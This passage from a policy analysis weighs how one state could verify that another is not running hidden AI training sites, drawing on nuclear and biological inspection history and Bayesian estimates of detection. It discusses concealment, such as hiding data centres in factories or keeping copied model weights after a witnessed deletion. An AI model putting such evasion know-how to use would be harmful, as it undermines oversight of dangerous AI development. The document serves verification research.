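|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
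| Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| No Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Outdated agreement for states with little or no material | 11 | No conclusion |
| Iran | 1 | No conclusion for material at several facilities |

Only 41% of these states received the stronger finding, known as the broader conclusion, but going without it is not in itself grounds for suspicion. The EU (2026) noted in a statement to the IAEA's board that Ukraine had again not received it because conditions outside the country's control kept inspectors from some of its nuclear material. The IAEA had found nothing there to cause concern.

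Neither the United States nor China is among the 182. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they have voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA reports only on material in selected facilities. An AI agreement that required both to show they had no undeclared data centres would therefore demand more of them than the IAEA ever has.

### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, Iraq's declarations were correct but incomplete. It had declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the highly enriched uranium that fuelled them. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors checked the fuel again and found it all there.

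Elsewhere on the same campus, and at sites the inspectors never visited, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Its main method, electromagnetic separation, needs electricity on an industrial scale, and Iraq was building large plants for it at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. It also had a centrifuge project and a centre for weapons design. Intelligence agencies were little better than the inspectors at finding these sites. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study for the US Air Force, records that planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began. Inspectors later identified more than 20 nuclear sites.

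Inspectors found Iraq's undeclared uranium enrichment programme because Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspections anywhere. A defector and satellite images helped them decide where to go. In June 1991 a team caught up with a convoy removing enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted the programme soon afterwards.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) traces the Additional Protocol to this discovery and to trouble with North Korea around the same time. North Korea had declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign. The inspectors' samples pointed to several campaigns, so the declaration was probably incomplete. The inspectors detected this omission through chemical analysis alone, before anyone showed them a secret site. When the IAEA asked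 to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

### South Africa's past inventory

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, began a seventh, and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its enriched uranium without explaining what it had been for. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a test site in the Kalahari desert.

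The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. Inspectors studied years of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant and compared the natural uranium that went in with the enriched and depleted uranium that came out. An early calculation suggested that the plant could have produced more weapons material than South Africa had declared. After further work, the IAEA reported in September 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made, given the uncertainties.

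South Africa is the most encouraging of the five cases, but the conditions were unusually good. The government wanted to be believed, so it opened sites beyond those it had declared, let inspectors question people from the programme and had its test shafts filled in under IAEA supervision. Although the weapons material had come from one small plant, the inspectors' work took about two years.

### The Soviet biological programme

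The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. It also does not require states to declare facilities, so inspectors would have no declared sites to check. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people.

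In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. US officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day, and published the result in *Science* in 1994. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had already defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme from the inside, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had acknowledged the programme in 1992.

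Western governments therefore suspected the truth for more than a decade without being able to prove it. The case is also a warning about relying on informants. The example of B's hidden site assumed that each person who knew had a 0.1% chance per year of giving A credible information. At that rate, Biopreparat, with 30,000 people, would almost certainly have produced an informant in its first year, but it existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik left. One informant in 450,000 person-years is a rate of roughly 0.0002% per year, about 450 times lower. The comparison is rough, since many employees didn't know what their work was for and Western agencies may have had sources they never revealed, but 0.1% still looks much too high for a closed country.

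### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After 1991, Iraq was the obvious place to expect a hidden programme because it had already concealed one, and until 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme. When inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence, Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons.

Before the invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at over 400 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpile. On 7 March, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also reported that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

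A state that has given up its weapons can still look very much like one that is hiding them, as Iraq did before the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the US government after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had done much of the destruction secretly and without proper records, so it could not account for old weapons even when it was telling the truth. The group also thought Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to keep believing he might have such weapons.

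Two official inquiries explained how the mistake had lasted. A US commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed from the start that Iraq was hiding something. They accepted reports that fitted this assumption and discounted those that didn't, so they took a clean inspection as evidence of good concealment. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that analysts had tended to overreact to earlier errors. Having underestimated Iraq before 1991, they leaned towards the worst case a decade later.

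### Iran before and after the strikes

An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while Iran was still building it. Under the original reporting rule, a country had to submit a new facility's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a plant could be nearly finished before the country had to report it. A newer rule requires the information as soon as the country decides to build. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't follow it.

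Other work came to light much later. Inspectors took samples in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared, as the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in June 2025. At another undeclared site, Lavisan-Shian, the IAEA (2025) believes that somebody drilled flakes from a disc of uranium metal and chemically processed them at least twice. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that several such sites were part of an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

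Iran denies this. In a reply circulated by the IAEA, Iran said that it had declared all its material and activities and had not found out where the particles came from. It also objected to the use of intelligence from other governments. The finding concerned past activity, and before the 2025 strikes the IAEA reported no indication of a current systematic weapons programme, according to EurAsian Times' *‘No Undeclared Nuclear Enrichment Facility’ In Country*.

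On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Some returned to undamaged sites later in the year, but further American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped their work again.

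The IAEA estimates that on the day the bombing started, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, and the rest is an estimate. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* recounts an interview in which Grossi said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA can also report on the Bushehr power plant, where inspectors worked in June, September and October 2026. It has used commercial satellite images to describe bomb damage and regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium.

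The IAEA doesn't know how much enriched uranium Iran has now, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. It has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026 that the agency doesn't even know exactly where the declared plant at Isfahan is or whether the plant contains nuclear material. And because Iran no longer applies the Additional Protocol, the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that there are no undeclared activities elsewhere.

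The IAEA said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Iranian news site Tabnak rightly pointed out that this does not prove that a diversion took place. The IAEA's finding is a third possible result, alongside "we found nothing wrong" and "we found a violation", and a government that treats it as either of those is adding its own judgement.

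The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the gap, though neither side's argument makes the missing uranium easier to find. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States argued in the FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that Iran can arrange inspections when it wants to, as it has at Bushehr. Iran's ambassador replied in November that blaming his country confuses the victim with the aggressor, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported. Iran's safety argument has some force for the bombed sites but much less for the undamaged ones. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

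### In which direction the judgements went wrong

In 2003 Libya gave up a centrifuge programme that the IAEA had not detected, though American and British intelligence had been following it. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. The United States suspected in 1998 that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors went there in 1999, after long negotiations, and found empty tunnels.

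| Case | What outsiders believed | What was true | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed or not proved in time** | | | |
| Iraq, up to 1991 | Declared material in order; a weapons effort far smaller than the real one | Several enrichment projects and weapons design | Defeat in war, a defector, inspections anywhere |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s to 1992 | Strong suspicion in some governments, no proof | A programme with tens of thousands of staff | Defectors, then an admission |
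| Iran, up to 2002 | No public finding of a secret enrichment plant | Natanz under construction | An opposition group |
| Libya, up to 2003 | Nothing found by the IAEA | A centrifuge programme | Foreign intelligence and Libya's own decision |
| Syria, up to 2007 | Nothing found by the IAEA | Very probably a reactor | Foreign intelligence |
| **Falsely suspected** | | | |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | A secret nuclear facility | Empty tunnels | A visit |
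| Iraq, 2002–03 | Active weapons programmes | Programmes ended years earlier | Occupation and a full search |
| **Rightly suspected** | | | |
| South Africa, from 1977 | A weapons programme | Six bombs, later dismantled | An admission and a reconstructed inventory |
| North Korea, 1992 | An incomplete plutonium declaration | Very probably more plutonium than declared | Samples, though inspectors never completed the account |

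The table has more missed programmes than false suspicions, but those numbers aren't error rates. The table can't include programmes that nobody discovered, and it leaves out the many countries that had no programme and that nobody suspected. A false suspicion also stays unresolved unless somebody eventually gets inside to check. The official in A can conclude only that both errors happen and that routine inspection of declared sites rarely uncovered a secret programme. Outsiders usually needed a defector, foreign intelligence or a change of policy by the government concerned to find one.

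According to Butler's review, the miss of 1991 also made the false alarm of 2003 more likely. Similarly, if A once overlooked a hidden data centre in B, its analysts might well be too quick to suspect ordinary industrial sites, such as steelworks, for the next ten years.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium because it requires large plants. Allison and Herzog point out that a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory, which is much harder to observe. AI chips play a role similar to that of the nuclear materials, because outsiders can count them and look for the power they use, whereas a research team working on better algorithms might occupy one floor of an office building.

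*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI computing between missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one obvious purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or weapons, so an inspector who finds one must still work out what it is for. A data centre is as visible as a silo, but its purpose is as unclear as a fermenter's because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. For claims about research or algorithms, the Soviet biological programme is probably a closer guide than any nuclear case.

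Some of the legal lessons apply directly to data centres. B should have to declare a data centre when it decides to build one, not shortly before the chips arrive. Inspectors need a right to visit undeclared sites, as under the Additional Protocol, and B shouldn't be able to withdraw that right easily.

Iran's experience gives B a reason to resist these measures. The Business Times noted that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for attacks. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. The worry goes back at least to 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. If B gives A a list of its data centres, B will want to know who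 else might use the addresses.

### Where it fails

Uranium work leaves evidence that can last for decades. Particles in Iran led inspectors to work that was more than 15 years old, and depleted uranium helped them reconstruct South Africa's production. Computation leaves no comparable evidence. It produces no by-product that inspectors could measure later, and a chip that has completed a forbidden run looks like any other once its memory is cleared. If A's inspectors entered B's hidden hall a year late, they could prove that B had failed to declare 10,000 chips, but they might never learn what the chips had done. To reconstruct the chips' past use, they would depend on logs and electricity bills that B had kept. Inspectors therefore have to start monitoring before the period they want to verify.

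Missing chips can also keep computing for as long as inspectors lack access, whereas Iran's missing stockpile is no larger than it was in June 2025 if Iran has enriched nothing since. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify that stockpile for 17 months. In that time, B's 10,000 hidden chips could perform about 1.8e26 FLOP, enough for the named run and most of another.

The IAEA sets "timeliness goals" for this reason. They determine how often inspectors must verify material to give assurance that nobody has diverted it, and the goal for highly enriched uranium outside a reactor is one month (IAEA 2025, a report on Iran). A comparable goal for chips would depend on how many might be missing. With 32,000 missing chips, B could finish the named run in 90 days, so an annual count would come too late.

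The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is that software can be copied. South Africa could melt down its bombs and let inspectors weigh the uranium, which could not also be in a second vault. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on a drive the size of a paperback, so B could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. Daley warns that a system that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A could still demand that B give up the undeclared chips, but no inspection could establish that B had kept no copy of the model.

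## Estimating the chance that a hidden programme exists

The official in A has no historical error rate to apply to B, but still has to judge how likely it is that B is hiding a programme once every check has come back clean. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. It doesn't supply the starting values, and all of those used here are illustrative.

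Suppose A's analysts begin with an 80% chance that B has no prohibited programme, a 12% chance that it has one on declared chips and an 8% chance that it has one elsewhere. Out of 1,000 countries in B's position, they would expect 800 to have no programme, 120 to have one on declared chips and 80 to have one elsewhere.

Inspectors now audit the declared sites and find nothing. If the audit is perfect, B can't be one of the 120 countries cheating at declared sites. That leaves 880 countries, of which 80 are cheating at hidden sites, so the chance that B has a programme is 80/880, or 9.1%. The chance of a hidden site has risen from 8% to 9.1% because the audit has ruled out cheating at declared sites.

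Next, A searches for undeclared sites with methods that would find one 70% of the time. The search would expose 56 of the 80 cheats and miss 24. If it finds nothing in B, B is one of the 824 remaining countries, 24 of which are cheats, so the chance that B has a programme is 24/824, or 2.9%.

For a hypothesis H (B has a programme) and evidence E (the search found nothing), the general rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

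P(H) is the probability before the evidence, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if H were true. The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

After the audit, the odds of a hidden programme are 80 to 800, or 0.1. If there is a programme, a search comes back clean 30% of the time. If there isn't, we assume for now that it always does. A clean search therefore lowers the odds to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is again a probability of 2.9%.

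The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. A check that would come back clean whether or not B was cheating has a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. B's proof about the named run has a ratio close to 1 for hidden sites, because B could publish the same proof whether or not it had any.

The answer depends heavily on both inputs. The table shows the doubt left after the perfect audit and one clean search, with the figure for declared chips held at 12%.

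| Initial chance of a hidden site | Search finds 30% | Search finds 70% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 8% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17.1% | 8.1% | 1.4% |

A perfect audit is also a generous assumption. If the audit caught only 90% of programmes on declared chips, it would miss 12 of the 120, and the chance of a hidden programme after the search would be 4.3% instead of 2.9%.

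### What a second search adds

Suppose A pays for another search that also finds 70% of hidden sites. If the two searches are fully independent, a site missed by the first is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. The new search would then find 70% of the remaining 24 sites, and a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden programme from 2.9% to 0.9%. If the new search has the same blind spots as the first, it would miss the same 24 sites, and a clean result would leave the chance at 2.9%.

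Most real pairs of searches fall somewhere between. Suppose that neither method could ever find 20% of hidden sites, and that each finds 87.5% of the others, so that each still finds 70% overall. Two clean searches leave 2.1%, and no number of further searches can take the doubt below 2.0%. In general, if a share b of hidden sites is invisible to every method and each search finds a fraction q of the rest, the odds after n clean searches are

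odds before × [b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^n].

The last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but b doesn't. Each check that could find the violation therefore lowers the doubt, but never below the floor set by the shared blind spots. In this example, a new method that found only 30% of the otherwise invisible sites would lower the doubt to about 1.4%, which is further than a hundred more searches of the old kind could lower it.

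Allison and Herzog assume in their model of nuclear proliferation that monitoring has at least a 10% chance of uncovering a secret programme, however well it is hidden. The value of repeated searches depends on how that 10% arises. If each search had an independent 10% chance of finding a programme, 22 clean searches would cut the odds that one exists about tenfold. If instead a search would always find 10% of programmes and never find the rest, searches after the first would add no evidence.

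Layers of evidence are rarely independent because a single fact about a site can defeat several of them. Being inside a working factory, for example, may make a hall look ordinary in satellite images, infrared images and electricity readings. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but three of these (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) depend at least partly on people who know about the programme. If B had chosen those people for their loyalty, all three would be weaker. B also knows about many of A's methods, so it will tend to build sites that several of them miss.

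The official should therefore ask where each report came from. Two agencies relying on the same informant, or the same trade database, have supplied only one piece of evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes a better approach, estimating the country's computing capacity twice, from the chips it obtained and from what its models need for training and use. A smuggled chip missing from the trade records could still show up in the second estimate, because it is used to serve customers. But a secret programme has no public models or customers, so a chip missing from the records and used only for that programme would appear in neither estimate.

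### What an alarm means

The calculation so far assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that it raises one in 10% of honest countries. After the audit, the search would raise an alarm in 80 of the 800 honest countries and 56 of the 80 cheats. If it raised an alarm in B, the chance that B has a programme would be 56/136, or about 41%.

B would still be more likely innocent than guilty, even though the search catches most cheats and clears 90% of honest countries. Honest countries outnumber cheats ten to one in this example, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A clean result is also slightly weaker evidence of innocence than before, since 24 of the 744 countries cleared, or 3.2%, are cheats.

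The 41% applies to B as a whole, and the chance that any particular suspicious building contains the programme can be far lower. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests looking for large cooling towers beside small buildings, and notes that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If B's buildings were similar and A looked at 10,000 of them, about 300 innocent ones would have a tower. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and large hospitals can also draw power as steadily as a data centre. Scher and Thiergart note that some methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

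An alarm therefore justifies a closer look, but it is weak grounds for an accusation. Suppose A's inspectors visit the suspect building, and such a visit would confirm a real programme 95% of the time. If they find nothing, the odds of a programme fall from 0.7 to 0.035, a probability of 3.4%, which is almost as low as if there had been no alarm. This estimate holds only if the alarm pointed to the right building.

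False alarms also accumulate. An honest country would have a 65% chance of triggering at least one over ten independent searches. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because analysts can always detect more by treating more things as suspicious.

### Deterrence and displacement

The calculation so far treats B's conduct as fixed, but B knows that A will audit the declared sites. Some governments that would have cheated there will decide not to cheat (deterrence), and others will move the programme to hidden sites (displacement). If half do each, then of the 120 countries that would have cheated on declared chips, 60 become honest and 60 join the 80 with hidden sites.

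| Out of 1,000 countries | Nobody reacts | Half give up, half move |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 800 | 860 |
| Caught by the audit | 120 | 0 |
| Hidden site, found by the search | 56 | 98 |
| Hidden site, missed | 24 | 42 |
| Doubt after a clean audit and search | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The audit reduces the number of cheats from 200 to 140, but it raises the number that nobody catches from 24 to 42, and those are the ones that matter after a clean result. An official who ignored displacement would then put the chance of a hidden programme at 2.9%, when the right figure is 4.7%.

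The chance of a hidden programme would reach 2.9% if only 9% of the 120 moved and the rest gave up. If more moved, the simple calculation would be too optimistic. The search alone would leave the chance at about 15%, so this isn't an argument against the audit.

A good search also deters cheating. If the prospect of it persuaded half of the 140 remaining cheats to give up, the doubt would fall to 2.2%. But monitoring can deter B only if B knows about it and believes in it, so a secret method may catch more programmes but prevent fewer.

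In Allison and Herzog's model, the rate at which states attempt secret nuclear programmes rises when concealment gets well ahead of detection, up to four times its starting level. In their scenario with the fastest AI progress, this raises the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years from 0.40 to 1.44. They based the fourfold limit on plausibility rather than precedent, but weak detection probably does encourage more programmes as well as miss more of them.

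### Choosing the starting probability

One starting point is the record of past cases. Allison and Herzog assume that a secret nuclear weapons attempt starts somewhere in the world about once every 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year. They get a similar figure by assuming that roughly ten technically capable states each have a 0.5% chance of starting one per year. They also count four programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, which gives a rate of about 0.11 a year. Excluding the two that began before 1991 lowers it to 0.06.

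Four cases are so few that, by the usual statistical method, they are compatible with any rate from about 0.03 to 0.3 a year. The count also includes only programmes that were discovered. If outsiders discover 70% of all programmes, the true rate would be about 0.17 a year.

Applying any of this to B requires judging B's motives. In an informal debate about covert AI projects, one participant doubted that the United States or China would attempt one after agreeing to strict limits, because both governments would be afraid of AI by then. Another replied that fear would make them agree to a lower limit, but each would still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it. Both arguments are plausible, and an official could reasonably start with an estimate anywhere from 2% to 20% that B has a hidden programme.

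A structured procedure can at least make the estimate less arbitrary. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert makes a private estimate, the group discusses why the estimates differ, and each expert privately revises their own before the estimates are combined. The analysts should write down their prior probabilities before the search results arrive. Otherwise they may choose priors that produce the answer they already believe.

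### How well supported the detection rates are

Published judgements about finding hidden AI sites range from pessimistic to very confident, and hardly any are based on measurements. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, but that nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every one below. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges this narrow basis and describes concealment as under-investigated. The official cannot infer from Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts how often a search would find a site that B had tried to hide.

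Allison and Herzog use a detection rate of about 90%, taken from the IAEA's target for detecting the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. They apply it to undeclared enrichment, where inspectors have no declared inventory to check. The starting values of their model imply that detection is almost certain, but the earlier cases give little support for that.

Other sources don't give a numerical estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a secret training network would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites, so nobody could be sure they would all keep it secret. The argument is persuasive for a network that large but much less so for a single building with 50 staff. Scher and Thiergart expect human sources to "add confidence" but don't say how much. *Verifying Restrictions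 on Frontier AI Research* ranks 28 verification mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects, by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

The AI Futures Project is more confident that somebody would detect a large covert programme. Larsen and his co-authors drew on tabletop exercises and conversations with experts. Their judgement deserves some weight, but they are estimating how well a deal they recommend would catch cheats.

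Chip smuggling is a rare case where we can compare detected activity with an estimated total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found documented evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate of the true total is 660,000. On those figures, investigators and journalists had documented about 45% of the smuggling. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the documented share could be anywhere from 19% to practically all of it. The detection rate for hidden data centres could be quite different, but the example gives some idea of how wide the range of uncertainty might be.

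A could also test its own analysts by removing ten known sites from their records, asking them to search the region and counting how many they find. If they found seven, the 95% interval for their true detection rate would be about 35% to 93%. In the example, the chance that a hidden programme exists after a clean search would then be anywhere between 0.7% and 6.1%. The test would also be too easy unless somebody had tried to conceal the ten sites.

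A single detection rate also averages over sites of different sizes. Suppose that half of the 80 hidden sites are large and the search finds 90% of them, while the other half are small and it finds 50%. The average detection rate is still 70%, and the chance of a hidden programme after a clean search is still 2.9%, but 20 of the 24 missed sites are small and only 4 are large. A clean search therefore reduces the chance of a large programme much more than the chance of a small one.

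### Repeated searches and time

Regular searches help if each has a new chance of finding the site, but B may also start a new programme between them. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year, and A carries out an independent search every year that finds 70% of hidden sites. The estimated chance that a hidden programme exists would eventually settle at about 0.4% just after each clean search and rise to 1.4% just before the next. It would never reach zero, even if the searches had no blind spots.

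Small annual risks also add up over a long agreement. If states start secret programmes at a steady rate λ and each escapes detection with probability m, the chance of at least one undetected programme in T years is

1 − e^(−λmT).

At Allison and Herzog's worldwide rate of 0.05 attempts a year, a search that misses 30% of attempts has about a 14% chance of missing at least one over ten years. The formula treats attempts as independent, which Allison and Herzog admit is unrealistic because one state's programme may prompt another's.

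A year without a whistleblower is also evidence against a hidden programme, but its strength depends on how likely a report would have been if the programme existed. If 500 insiders each had a 0.1% chance per year of coming forward, a silent year would lower the estimated chance of a hidden programme from 2.9% to 1.8%. At the far lower rate suggested by the Soviet biological programme, the chance of any report would be only about 0.1% a year, and the estimate would stay at 2.9%.

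The detection rate will change. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, after three years a site with new chips could do the same work as B's hidden 15-megawatt site on less than 4 megawatts, well below the size at which Clymer's classifier failed. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but flood analysts with noise and disinformation. More data could therefore bring more false alarms as well as more discoveries. The article forecasts that human sources will become more important as a result, though AI may help counterintelligence services predict where foreign officers will operate.

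Early improvements in detection may matter most. In Allison and Herzog's model, three large upgrades within six years almost eliminate the ten-year risk if AI helps concealment slowly, but barely reduce it if concealment improves at the fastest rate, with capabilities doubling every seven months.

### What an offer of access says about intentions

B's response to an inspection request is evidence even before any inspector arrives. Suppose an honest B would accept broad inspections 60% of the time and a B with a hidden site would accept them 30% of the time. If the estimated chance of a hidden site starts at 2.9%, an acceptance would lower it to 1.5% and a refusal would raise it to 5.0%.

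A refusal moves the estimate so little because an honest B may also have secrets to protect. If better safeguards for confidential information meant that an honest B would accept 95% of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate much further, to about 30%. Protecting B's secrets therefore also helps A, because a refusal is then less likely to have an innocent explanation.

An offer is evidence of restraint only if it would be risky for a cheating government to make. B could safely invite inspectors to a declared hall whether or not it had a hidden site elsewhere, so that invitation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A cheating government would find it much harder to offer A a standing right to choose any building and enter it within a day.

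The official should not count the same evidence twice. A government that has a hidden site and accepts inspections anyway probably expects the inspectors to miss it. Once B has accepted, A should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that inspectors would find a hidden site if there were one. If that estimate fell from 70% to 40%, a clean inspection would leave a 0.9% chance that B has a hidden site, whereas multiplying the original figures would give 0.4%.

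## What a hidden programme could achieve

Suppose A's search missed an undeclared site where B has 10,000 H100-equivalents. The official then needs to know what those chips could produce, which a FLOP count indicates only indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. A limit on FLOP restricts only compute, and better algorithms or data can make a model more capable without increasing the FLOP count.

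Researchers express the combined effect as

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If new methods reach the same test scores with a third of the FLOP, a 1e26 FLOP run with them matches a 3e26 FLOP run with the old methods.

With today's methods, B's hidden site would need about 289 days for the named run. If a year of improvement in methods cut the compute needed to a third, the same capability would take about 96 days. A cut to a sixth would reduce that to about 48 days. B wouldn't get its first model sooner by waiting a year for those methods, because 365 days of waiting plus 48 of training is longer than 289.

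The improvement matters more for A's monitoring, because A has to be able to find much smaller sites. To match the named run within 90 days, B would need about 10,700 hidden chips after a year of threefold progress, or 5,400 after a year of sixfold progress, instead of 32,000.

B's declared and permitted training becomes more valuable too. The permitted runs in the invented ledger came to about 3.7e26 FLOP in total. After a year of sixfold progress, a permitted run of 5e25 FLOP would achieve as much as a 3e26 FLOP run using the methods available when the two sides set the limit, without B breaking any rule. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model.

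### How quickly methods improve

Published estimates of this progress run from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and assumed that

capability = k × log(F) + s,

where F is the training FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and s is the quality of the methods. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls each year by a factor of exp(Δs/k), where Δs is the yearly rise in s. Their averages are 0.297 for Δs and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six. But k is inside the exponent, so a small error in it changes the answer a great deal, and they could measure it in only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implies fourfold progress and another twentyfold.

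In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the smallest training run needed to reach a given score shrinks after someone first reaches it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. A critic objected that two inefficient models had inflated the result, but withdrew the objection after Scher removed them and the median stayed at 16-fold while the average fell to 44-fold. The critic still thought the method was unreliable because the results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher expected a rate of about 20-fold for the following year.

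Studies that measure something narrower find lower figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and finds about 1.6-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the falling price of using open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware and finds about threefold. That figure is for the cost of running a model, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds it close to estimates for training. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

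Anson Ho reviews most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and calls it "pretty shoddy". His best guess is tenfold a year. The table applies five of the estimates to B's hidden site, assuming steady progress.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Days the site would need after a year | When 90 days would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Not given | 181 | After 30 months |
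| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 96 | After 13 months |
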